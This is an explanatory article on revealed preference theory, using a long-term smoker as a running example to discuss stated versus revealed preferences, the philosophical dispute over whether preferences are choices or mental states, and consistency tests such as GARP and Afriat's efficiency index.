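# Revealed preference: what people's choices show about what they want

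## From what people do to what they want

A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person because they chose one option when another was available. A shopper who takes tea from a shelf that also holds coffee reveals a preference for tea. Economists reason this way when they estimate demand or judge a policy, as do designers of recommendation systems and AI assistants when they try to work out what their users want. The inference is unlikely to be wrong for tea, but it is harder to tell what people want from the fact that they smoke.

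The machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans illustrate the difficulty with a long-term smoker called Bob, who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everybody. Bob may value smoking, knowing its downsides and thinking it worth them. Or he may smoke without valuing it, because he is addicted and either refuses to believe what cigarettes do to his health or assumes he would relapse after any treatment.

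If Bob took the hypothetical cure the day it appeared, an observer could conclude that he had been smoking against his own wishes. Bob turns it down, but he could do so either because he enjoys cigarettes or because he thinks no cure will last. The theory that he values smoking will correctly predict his behaviour in a great many situations, so more observation of the same kind gives no reason to drop it, and there is a proof that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes. An observer could ask Bob, who might say that he wants to quit, as 67.7% of American adult smokers did in 2022, according to *Adult Smoking Cessation*.

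### Why rely on choices at all

We could ask Bob what he wants, but studying his purchases has advantages. Choices are plentiful. Surveys take effort to run, while ordinary life produces records of purchases, journeys and clicks, and the logs of a large social network hold trillions of them. Choosing also means giving something up. Bob buys every packet with money he could have spent elsewhere, whereas he gives up nothing by telling his doctor that he means to stop.

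Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies that compared what people say they would pay for a product with what they will pay when the answer binds them. With nothing at stake, people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, and by more for expensive products. In one common binding procedure, the participant names a maximum price and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named one, the participant must buy at the drawn price. Participants do best to name the most they would really pay, because a higher answer risks an overpriced purchase and a lower one risks missing a bargain.

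Another result in the same analysis complicates the advice to watch what people do and ignore what they say. In some of the studies, people stated directly what they would pay. In others, they chose repeatedly among imaginary offers, and researchers inferred a price from the pattern. The imaginary choices exaggerated what people would pay by about ten percentage points more than the direct answers did. Choices are evidently no more truthful than statements when no money is at stake, so much of the reliability of real choices must come from having to pay.

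People also misdescribe themselves even when they have no motive to exaggerate. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted help with a piece of writing, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. The effort the writing would take, which they ranked lower, had a correlation of about 0.6. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they cared about with their ratings of AI responses and found a partial match. People who said a quality mattered to them did prefer the models that other people saw as having it. But when the researchers measured signs of that quality in the text itself, these people did not favour the responses with more of them.

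*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of words and choices. In the study, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received a person's 13 choices, and another received only the written instructions. Each then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent with the instructions was right 71% of the time. As few as two past choices were as useful for prediction as the instructions.

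Three percentage points is a modest lead, and the instructions worked better for about a quarter of the participants. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices, so the problem seems to be that people aren't good at putting their wants into words. Another limitation is that the scoring rewarded agents for reproducing people's mistakes. Ellis and Huang counted an agent as right when it matched what the person went on to choose, and some of the lotteries were included because they tend to draw out inconsistent choices.

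Asking people what they want still has one clear advantage over observing what they choose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out, people have preferences about things they will never get to choose; a ticket holder prefers winning the lottery to losing it, but cannot choose to win. Bob may wish that he had never started smoking. No purchase could reveal that wish, and the only practical way to learn of it is for him to tell us.

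### Samuelson's aim

The theory of revealed preference began as an attempt to do without such reports and any other appeal to the mind. Economists of the 1870s explained demand by utility, by which they meant quantities of pleasure and pain that nobody could observe. Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that by the 1930s many had replaced these quantities with rankings of better and worse, but the rankings were still in the consumer's head. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice. His theory mainly requires choices to be consistent, so that someone who chooses A when B is available chooses B only when A is not. Ian Little, writing in 1949 and quoted by Martins, thought this scientifically more respectable, since consistent behaviour should be explicable "without reference to anything other than behavior". The dispute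 about Bob then disappears, because the theory does not treat valuing a cigarette as anything more than choosing it. Most economists kept Samuelson's methods but did not follow him in abandoning mental states.

### The terms, applied to a smoker

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | An action that a person takes when another was open to them | Bob buys cigarettes in a shop that also sells nicotine gum. |
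| Revealed preference | A preference that an observer attributes to a person because they chose one option when another was available | The shopkeeper concludes that Bob prefers cigarettes to gum. |
| Stated preference | What a person says they want | Bob tells his doctor that he would like to stop. |
| Reflective preference | What a person endorses, or would endorse, after adequate information and thought | After a calm look at the medical evidence, Bob would want to give up. |
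| Utility | A number for each option, higher for options the person prefers | If Bob prefers cigarettes to gum, cigarettes get 2 and gum gets 1. |
| Reward function | Numbers assigned to states and actions that represent how much a person wants them | Smoking a cigarette gets +3, and a morning of coughing gets −1. |
| Policy | A rule saying what a person does in each situation | Bob smokes after meals and never in the car. |
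| Behavioural model | The assumed rule by which wants produce behaviour, including any biases | An observer assumes that Bob gives tomorrow half the weight of today. |
| Bias | A systematic departure of choices from what would best serve the person's wants, as opposed to random error | Bob underrates the harm of every cigarette, day after day. |

Utility in this modern sense only represents a ranking. If Bob ranks cigarettes above gum, we can assign them utilities of 2 and 1, or 200 and 1, and the ranking is the same. A reward function is more detailed because it assigns a number to each moment and action in a course of behaviour, and the sizes of those numbers matter when we add them up.

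Suppose that one cigarette brings Bob the +3 in the table and then five mornings of coughing at −1 each. The total is −2, so Bob would not smoke it if he counted every morning in full, but he does. An observer who assumes that he counts everything in full has to revise the numbers and conclude that the cigarette is worth more to him than five mornings of coughing. If the observer instead assumes that Bob gives later mornings half weight, the total is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which explains his choice without changing the numbers. The same act therefore leads to different accounts of what Bob wants, and the only difference is the behavioural model that the observer assumes.

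### Predicting, judging and acting

How much this disagreement matters depends on how the observer will use the answer. A tobacco company forecasting next year's sales only needs to predict what Bob will buy. A health economist judging whether a cigarette tax leaves Bob better or worse off has to know whether he values smoking. An AI assistant that shops for Bob must decide whether to buy him cigarettes.

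A similar divide exists in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine learning methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that some researchers use these methods to make a machine copy an expert, so the inferred reward function need not match what the expert really wants as long as it improves the copying. Others use them to find out what a person prefers, so a wrong reward function is a failure even if it predicts behaviour well.

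Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, show that that failure can be complete. They imagine a man who knows what makes him happy but, through some fault in his mental "operating system", always does what makes him least happy. Suppose three dinners would bring him 3, 2 and 1 units of happiness. From the full menu he takes the dinner worth 1, and from the best two he takes the one worth 2. His choices are consistent, so an economist who gives the dinners utilities of −3, −2 and −1 can predict all his orders by assuming that he maximises utility. But those utilities rank the dinners in the reverse order of his welfare, and an assistant that relied on them would order him the dinner that makes him least happy.

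*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after they started. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were. A model that assumes workers accept the default would predict both results well, but it would not show how much they want to save. An official who inferred what workers want from their enrolment would reach opposite conclusions under the two rules.

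Beshears and colleagues accept that some choices show what people want. They see no reason to second-guess a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They distrust choices most when people accept a default passively, face a complicated decision, have little experience of its results, are the target of marketing, or must weigh the present against the future. Smoking meets several of these conditions. The industry has advertised heavily, the worst harm arrives decades later, and smokers can rarely learn from getting lung cancer because it usually kills them.

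They then describe six methods for working out what really serves a person's interests, and recommend drawing on all six because none is ideal. One of them, structural estimation, uses a behavioural model to describe how people choose, including their mistakes, and a separate set of normative axioms to decide which parts of the model should count towards their welfare. An economist might estimate a saver's caution about risk and her impatience from the same records, then count the caution towards her welfare and discard the impatience. That decision rests on the axioms, because the records don't show which estimate to discard.

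Knowing what would make someone better off does not settle how to act for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people choose out of moral principle, tradition and concern for others as well as for their own good. A woman who gives a tenth of her income to famine relief may be worse off for it, but an assistant that handles her accounts should still send the money. In Bob's case, Steinhardt and Evans think an assistant should at least not offer him cigarettes at odd moments. They deny that this is paternalism, because the assistant would be respecting Bob's values and not imposing someone else's. That defence works only if Bob does not value smoking. If he does, an assistant that holds back cigarettes he would welcome is wrong about what he values, even if the intention is kind. Many recommendation systems ignore the question of what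 users value. According to *Behavior Latticing* (2026), they still commonly optimise for clicks, viewing time and likes, although research has found that this can leave users worse off.

Getting from Bob's cigarettes to what he wants therefore takes several steps. The observer first decides whether the inference is about a pattern in Bob's choices or a state of his mind, and checks whether the choices are consistent with one another. Next, the observer assumes a model of Bob's behaviour and works backwards from his choices to a reward function, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman set out to do in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The observer then corrects the result for addiction and for wants that change over time, and allows for error in the model itself. Where Bob's behaviour still fits more than one account, the observer has to add a normative assumption about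 what counts as a want or a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot establish. This means deciding which of Bob's conflicting desires is his own, and what he would want with better information and more thought, before anyone acts on the answer.

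## Is a preference a pattern of choice or a state of mind?

When a health economist writes that Bob prefers smoking to giving up, she may mean only that he keeps buying cigarettes when he could stop. Or she may mean that he ranks smoking above giving up in his mind, and that this ranking causes him to buy them. Economists have argued since the end of the nineteenth century about which of these a preference is, and the answer determines what evidence could prove her wrong.

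### What the name covers

People defend quite different things as "revealed preference theory". In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, the philosopher Beck (2024) distinguishes between a research programme, a claim about evidence and a claim about what preferences are.

The research programme is the mathematics that grew out of Samuelson's requirement that choices be consistent. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the requirement and showed that if a person's choices satisfy the stronger version, some utility function implies the same demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict others. The programme began as an attempt to rid economics of utility, but economists now use it to calculate utility, and they can do so without taking a view about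 minds.

The claim about evidence is that economists should test their theories only against people's choices. What Bob tells his doctor would not count as evidence, and neither would a scan of his brain.

One view is that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. On this view, to say that Bob prefers cigarettes to gum is just to say that he would take cigarettes in certain circumstances when gum was available. Beck calls this behaviourism, after the school of psychology that tried to define mental states by behaviour. It covers only the economist's technical term, so an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and be talking about her tastes. The rival view, mentalism, is that a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices.

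Someone can accept the claim about evidence and still be a mentalist. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) compares economics with archaeology, where the evidence is old pots and pans but the subject is how people lived. The reverse combination is also possible. *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* (Clarke, 2016) defends the idea that preferences are shorthand for choices, but rejects most of the other doctrines that economists took from positivism, a philosophical movement whose followers were suspicious of anything unobservable.

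### Economics without minds

In their 2008 case for "mindless economics", the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that choices are the only admissible evidence and that a theory means no more than what it implies about choices. On this view, two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. Suppose one economist thinks that Bob enjoys cigarettes, and another thinks that he is addicted and that he expects any cure to fail. If they predict the same purchases in every situation, then by Gul and Pesendorfer's standard they don't disagree.

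Dietrich and List reply that other sciences do not work this way. Physicists had only theoretical reasons to believe in the Higgs boson until they built instruments that could detect it, and economists may likewise come to use evidence they once lacked. Psychologists largely abandoned behaviourism after Noam Chomsky criticised it in 1959. He argued that children could not learn language just by responding to stimuli. One sign of this is that they hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that random trial and error would produce.

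Dietrich and List share Gul and Pesendorfer's worry that some economists want to replace the theory of choice with neuroscience. But one can treat preferences as states of mind without wanting that. We can explain why Franz walks to Starbucks by saying that he wants coffee and believes Starbucks has some, without knowing what his neurons are doing. Dietrich and List hold that wants and beliefs are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either.

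### Which state of mind?

If preferences are mental states, we still need to know which ones. Amartya Sen complained in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools" that other economists used a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is good for him and what he thinks he ought to do. Sen distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you help even though you expect to be worse off for it.

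In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second then asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because the other boy's pleasure mattered more to him than a bigger apple, he would have no reason to be annoyed. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness while wanting the large one. An observer who saw him take the small apple and concluded that he was happier with it would be mistaken.

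The American philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees that people don't always choose what is best for their own welfare, but thinks that economists need only one concept of preference. He describes a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, subjective because it concerns the options as the person sees them, and total because it includes everything the person considers relevant, such as duty and good manners. The boy who takes the small apple therefore prefers taking it, all things considered, although he would enjoy the large one more.

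A drawback of making the evaluation total is that, as Beck notes, it becomes almost true by definition that someone who knows the facts chooses what she prefers. Hausman's account therefore allows for mistaken beliefs much more easily than for weakness of will.

### Coffee, tea and the contents of a preference

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) defends the behavioural view without Gul and Pesendorfer's restrictions on what a theory can mean. Thoma starts by observing that people choose from habit, on impulse, out of obligation or after long thought, and that psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Researchers have also applied the theory of choice to rats and pigeons. An economist who treats the mind as a black box can use the same model for all these people and animals, provided that they choose consistently.

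Thoma's main argument concerns what preferences are about. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are in the kitchen on both days. Her flatmate explains that she likes the taste of coffee better but wanted to keep calm for an important meeting on the second day.

Suppose the flatmate tries to put this into an economic model whose only options are "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea". Thoma has chosen each over the other, so she seems either inconsistent or indifferent. She is not indifferent, because on each day she would have taken a little extra trouble to find her chosen drink if the flatmate had misplaced it. To make her choices consistent, he has to describe the options in more detail, such as coffee on a day with a meeting and coffee on a day without one. He may also have to include how much milk is left, whether she is late and how good the tea is.

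Thoma doubts that people have attitudes towards options described in such detail. On an ordinary morning she is half asleep and thinks only of delicious coffee. She would have made tea if she had a meeting, but it doesn't occur to her that she has none. A model that treats coffee with a meeting and coffee without one as different options fits her choices, but she has no state of mind that matches it. A mentalist, who takes preferences to be states of mind, must either attribute to her an attitude she never formed or admit that the model does not apply to her.

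Detailed preferences also explain very little. Thoma imagines asking a child why she swapped one picture card for another. The child answers that she preferred the new card, but we wanted to know what she liked about it. She may have wanted to complete a set or win a game. Simple wants like these explain choices, and an economist can infer them from a pattern of choices without assuming that the pattern is itself a state of mind.

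Beck answers with functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whatever it is made of and whether or not the person is aware of it. Whatever leads Thoma to choose coffee on free days and tea before meetings can be her preference, even if most of it is unconscious and part of it is inactive on any given morning. Functionalism also leaves the details of the mind unspecified, so Beck denies that Thoma's view has any advantage in that respect.

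Thoma had anticipated that someone might count the whole process as the preference, and objected that doing so explains nothing extra. Beck replies with a version of Thoma's example. Suppose we observe her only on days without meetings, and give her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. This function accurately summarizes what she has done but misdescribes the mechanism that produces her choices, because that mechanism responds to meetings. A mentalist who proposes this utility function is therefore making a substantive claim about her that could turn out to be false.

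Beck's reply works against someone who counts only actual choices, but Thoma also counts what a person would choose. She too can say that the utility function is wrong, since it gives the wrong choice for the day of a meeting. Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice is a prediction rather than a choice. He thinks that anyone who predicts how a person would act if she believed certain options were open to her has already attributed a mental preference to her.

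Hausman also accepts that perfectly consistent preferences are an idealisation, and that a rough description of the options is often good enough. Thoma agrees, but argues in *Reply to Hausman* (2023) that the description which makes someone's choices consistent may not match that person's thoughts. She advises describing the pattern of choices first and then asking which mental states explain it. That seems sensible for Bob, because his purchases are easy to record but his reasons for them are disputed.

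### The wasabi problem

The first of two standard arguments against the behavioural view is about belief. In an example that Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. If preferences are choices, Sam prefers eating the wasabi, and we should expect her to do it again.

In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), the philosopher Francesco Guala describes two men, Tony and Vincent, who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but believes it is closed tonight. The two men make the same choice with opposite preferences, and we can tell their preferences apart only if we know what they believe.

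Samuelson's theory avoided this difficulty by assuming that shoppers know exactly what they are buying. Without that assumption, economists need to know people's beliefs before they can infer their preferences. But Guala points out that economists can infer beliefs from behaviour only if they already know the preferences. Tony might have eaten at Bella Napoli because he prefers it, or because he prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed.

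Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) concedes that economists must take account of beliefs, but only when they describe the options. They should describe each option in a way that fits the person's beliefs about it, and include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it was absent. Under this approach, Sam chose to eat what she took to be avocado, and Tony chose Bella Napoli from a list that did not include Vesuvio. A preference is still only a choice between options, so the economist makes no claim about motives.

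Hausman points out the awkward consequence that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice. Vincent picked from two restaurants and Tony from one, and nobody could discover this by watching them eat.

Beck asks why some beliefs belong in the description and others do not. Sam presumably also believes that the paste is green and that the spoon is metal. Thoma's rule leaves these beliefs out because, unlike the belief that the paste is avocado, they don't affect what Sam does. But the obvious reason the avocado belief affects what Sam does is that Sam likes avocado and does not like wasabi. Beck concludes that Thoma selects an option's features by what the person cares about, and so relies on motives after all.

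I would expect a defender of Thoma to answer that we can find out which beliefs matter by experiment.

An experimenter could tell Sam that the paste is wasabi, or that the spoon is plastic, and see whether she puts down the spoon or carries on. Nobody has to say why she reacts that way. A weaker version of Beck's point still holds, because the experiment collects exactly the information a mentalist would use to work out what Sam likes, and the two sides differ mainly in what they call it. But the claim that only choices count as evidence is much harder to maintain, since someone has to find out what Sam believes.

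### Can a choice explain itself?

The other standard argument, about causes, is that if Bob's preference for smoking is just his choosing to smoke, then "he smoked because he preferred to" means that he smoked because he smoked. Some defenders of the behavioural view accept this. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh 2023) quotes one of them, the economist Ken Binmore, who calls it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to think that someone chooses an option because it has more utility for her. In Binmore's view, we give the option more utility because she chooses it.

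The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks Binmore concedes too much. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020), she argues that we can explain a choice by showing how it fits into a wider pattern. Ian Little made a similar point in 1949 when he said that a map of England helps people understand the terrain, even though surveyors drew it only from the terrain.

Vredenburgh's later paper defends the stronger claim that behavioural preferences can be causes. She treats a preference as a disposition to choose the same thing in the same kind of situation, and takes her main example from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on a grid. Each animal stays where it is if a large enough share of its neighbours belong to its own group, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. When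 the groups are about equal in size, the animals end up mixed at random if the required share is below a third and segregated if it is above a third.

Changing the required share changes the outcome, and on a widely held account of causation, that is enough to make the animals' dispositions a cause of segregation. The model doesn't specify why they move. Some might be hostile to the other group and others might just like familiar company, but the result would be the same. Vredenburgh argues that when many different motives lead to the same behaviour, a behavioural explanation can even be better than a psychological one. She says the same of cases where a disposition depends as much on a person's surroundings as on the person, or where those surroundings leave little room for choice.

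Beck tests the idea by imagining that we change one choice and nothing else. In standard theory, someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers a coin toss that might win her coffee to one that might win her tea. If somebody jogs her arm so that she picks up the tea, she would presumably still bet on the coffee, because her liking for it has not changed. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever in her produces them, which is what a mentalist calls a preference.

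This is a good argument against identifying a preference with a single act, but Vredenburgh identifies it with a disposition, which a person still has when someone jogs their arm. Beck separately objects to the dispositional view, using another of Guala's examples. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and regrets that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Someone who knows of Tony's regret can guess that he would contribute if his neighbours did, before anyone has seen him do it. A behaviourist can describe the difference afterwards by saying that Tony gives when he expects others to give and Vince never does. But she cannot easily explain why the regret was a clue, and her description now includes Tony's expectations, which are states of mind.

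Schelling built his model to explain a pattern across a whole town, for which individual residents' motives may not matter. Beck accepts that economists explain large sets of choices better than single ones. But anyone who wants to predict what Tony would do in new circumstances has good reason to ask how he feels about the Christmas fair.

### Neither behaviour nor mind

Guala takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes. He rejects both of the usual answers, that preferences are patterns of choice and that they are states of mind. He compares the concept of preference to that of force in physics, which covers both gravity and electromagnetism although they work differently. A committee can prefer one candidate to another, and its voting rules may explain this, rather than anything resembling a human mind.

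Guala's view is close to functionalism, and he accepts that such dispositions could be called mental if playing the right role is enough to make something mental. But behavioural economists want their colleagues to study how people actually make decisions, while their opponents want to keep psychology out, and he thinks a broader definition of "mental" would not settle that dispute. He gives the theory of choice the task of explaining behaviour by preferences, and psychology the task of explaining why human beings have the preferences they do.

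### What Bob prefers

On the behavioural view, an economist who says that Bob prefers to smoke is describing what he buys. He buys cigarettes when he could buy gum or nothing, so her statement is true by definition, and nothing she learns about his cravings or regrets could make it false. Because the statement describes only his purchases, she would have to show separately that Bob is better off with what he chooses.

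Thoma's version is more informative when Bob turns down the cure. If he expects to relapse, the option he refuses is a course of treatment followed by more smoking. His refusal does not show that he would rather smoke than stop for good, because he does not believe the cure would make him stop for good. To describe the option correctly, though, the economist has to know what Bob expects, and she will probably have to ask him.

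A mentalist treats "Bob prefers smoking to stopping for good" as a hypothesis about Bob's mind, which could be false even if he has smoked every day for thirty years. Dietrich and List would let the economist test it against what Bob says as well as what he buys. If a doctor convinced him that the cure would last and he took it at once, that would be strong evidence that a false belief had kept him smoking.

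Addiction is a harder case for the mentalist. Suppose Bob knows all the facts, thinks he would be better off without cigarettes, and lights one anyway because the craving is too strong. We might ordinarily say he smokes against his preference. On Hausman's account he most likely prefers to smoke, because a total evaluation includes whatever moves him to choose, apart from his beliefs and the limits on what he can do. Two mentalists could therefore agree about everything in Bob's mind and still disagree about whether he prefers to smoke. Hausman need not say that smoking is good for Bob, since he denies that people always prefer what is better for them.

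Guala would say that Bob is disposed to buy cigarettes, given what he believes, and would leave it to psychologists to find out whether pleasure, habit or craving causes this. Their answer matters for judging a cigarette tax, because the tax may do Bob good if it helps him resist a craving he resents, but mostly costs him money if he values cigarettes and would keep buying them.

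## Testing choices for consistency, and what to do when they conflict

Before inferring a preference from Bob's purchases, an economist has to check that they are consistent. If Bob chooses cigarettes over gum on Monday and gum over cigarettes on Tuesday, with the same money and at the same prices, no single strict ranking of the two explains both choices. A behaviourist would have to say that Bob has no stable preference for either, while a mentalist would look for something that changed, such as what he believed about the gum.

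### The axioms

Shoppers seldom face the same prices twice, so the test uses price changes. Suppose Ana spends a total of 10 on rice and beans on each of two days. On the first day, rice costs 2 a kilo and beans cost 1, and she buys four kilos of rice and two of beans. On the second day, rice costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 2, and she buys two kilos of rice and four of beans.

| | Cost of 4 rice and 2 beans | Cost of 2 rice and 4 beans | What Ana buys |
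|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: rice 2, beans 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 rice and 2 beans |
| Day 2: rice 1, beans 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 rice and 4 beans |

On day 1 Ana bought the first basket, though she could have bought the second and had 2 left over, which suggests that she likes the first better. On day 2 she bought the second basket, though the first would also have left her with 2, which suggests the opposite.

The weak axiom of revealed preference, Samuelson's consistency requirement, rules this out. Let x₁ and p₁ be the basket and the prices on day 1, so that p₁·x₂ is what day 2's basket would have cost at day 1's prices. Basket xₜ is "revealed preferred" to basket xₛ if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, meaning that the shopper bought xₜ when xₛ cost no more. Under the weak axiom, if xₜ is revealed preferred to a different basket xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ > pₛ·xₛ, so she buys xₛ only when she cannot afford xₜ.

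Comparing choices two at a time can miss a contradiction among three or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She never reverses a choice between the same two stamps. But if she owns A, a dealer can charge her 10 cents to swap it for C, another 10 to swap C for B, and another 10 to swap B for A. She then has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. This "money pump" works only if she will pay for each swap regardless of what she has already paid, and a real collector might refuse.

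The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such cycles. Here xₜ R xₛ means that pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, and xₜ P xₛ means that pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·xₛ. GARP forbids any chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ in which xₖ P x₁. A violation needs at least one strict link, so GARP allows ties. A shopper who is indifferent between two equally priced baskets may buy one today and the other tomorrow, which the weak axiom forbids.

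### Afriat's theorem

Someone who always buys the basket she ranks highest among those she can afford, and who would always like a little more of something, will satisfy GARP. Afriat's theorem establishes the converse. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it for any finite list of purchases. The list satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function U such that

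U(xₜ) ≥ U(y) for every basket y with pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ.

"Strictly increasing" means that more of any good is better, and "concave" means roughly that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Without some assumption that people want more, any set of choices would pass the test, because a person who does not care what she gets maximises her utility whatever she buys.

A computer can check the condition easily. GARP holds exactly when we can give each purchase a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases,

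uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

We can think of uₜ as the utility of the basket bought on day t and λₜ as the value of an extra unit of money that day. Ana's purchases would require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive, so no utility function of this kind explains what she bought.

Now suppose that Ben faces the same prices but buys more of whatever is cheap. He takes two kilos of rice and six of beans on day 1, and six of rice and two of beans on day 2. Each basket costs him 10 and would have cost 14 on the other day, so he could not have afforded the other basket on either day, and he passes the test. The inequalities require only that u₂ exceed u₁ by no more than 4λ₁, and that u₁ exceed u₂ by no more than 4λ₂. We can set u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 3, or the reverse, with both λs equal to 1, so Ben's purchases are consistent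 with his preferring either basket. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) calls this underdetermination, meaning that an ordering exists but the data do not single it out.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and most people who make enough choices will fail it. In 1972 Afriat proposed an efficiency index that measures how badly they fail. For a number e between 0 and 1, xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if e(pₜ·xₜ) ≥ pₜ·xₛ, as though the shopper had only a fraction e of her budget. Her score is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear.

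Ana turned down a basket costing 8 when she spent 10. If e is above 0.8, 10e is more than 8, so her two choices still contradict each other. At e = 0.8, both comparisons become ties, which GARP permits, so her score is 0.8.

*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) supports reading this score as a measure of wasted money. If Ana likes the two baskets equally, she could have been just as satisfied spending 8 instead of 10 each day, so she wasted a fifth of her money. Another index measures how much a trader could extract from her. He could buy each basket on the day it costs 8 and sell it to her on the day she pays 10, making 4, or 20% of her total spending of 20.

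### Scoring real people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested the consistency of people's choices in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, using 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 problems on a computer, participants divided points between two accounts. The exchange rate between the accounts served as a price and varied from problem to problem. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and the participant kept only the points in that account. At the end, the computer selected one of the 25 problems and paid the participant €0.25 for each point kept in it.

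The average score was 0.881, so participants' budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. Silverman (2015), one of the experimenters, reported a median of 0.930, but a tenth of participants scored 0.676 or less. Older participants scored about five percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored about three points lower than people on high incomes.

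Choi and colleagues found that when the person who managed a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth on average, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. Also allowing for income in earlier years hardly changed the result. They concluded that the score reflects a general ability to make decisions, which affects how much wealth people accumulate over a lifetime.

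If so, people who choose consistently in an experiment should also do so in a shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They scored the consistency of each customer's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years, then had the same people make 22 choices much like those in the Dutch experiment. The average scores were nearly identical, at 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. Three other indices gave the same result.

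The supermarket scores were also less impressive than they look. Chen and colleagues randomly reassigned each person's ways of dividing her money among her budgets 10,000 times, then checked whether her real score beat at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In the experiment 77% of people passed, but in the supermarket only 23% did. Many shoppers scored well on budgets where their shuffled choices also scored well.

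In a second experiment, 302 other customers made choices about risk, about sharing money with a stranger, and about ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Some skill does seem to carry over from one set of laboratory choices to another, and it may be related to wealth, as in the Netherlands. But we can learn little from it about how consistently someone buys food. A family's monthly food purchases may also look inconsistent without any mistake, because the family wants stews in January and salads in July.

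### Passing with a bias, failing with good manners

Consistent choices can still be bad ones, because a person can make the same mistake every time. Suppose Bob underrates the harm of every cigarette by the same amount. His purchases then maximise a utility function in which cigarettes are less harmful than they really are, and he can score a perfect 1 for consistency. Rubinstein and Salant's man who always orders the dinner he will enjoy least would also score 1. *Who Is (More) Rational?* treats consistency as necessary for good decisions but not sufficient. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), which scores the purchases of a consumer panel, goes too far in equating satisfying GARP with "perfect decision-making".

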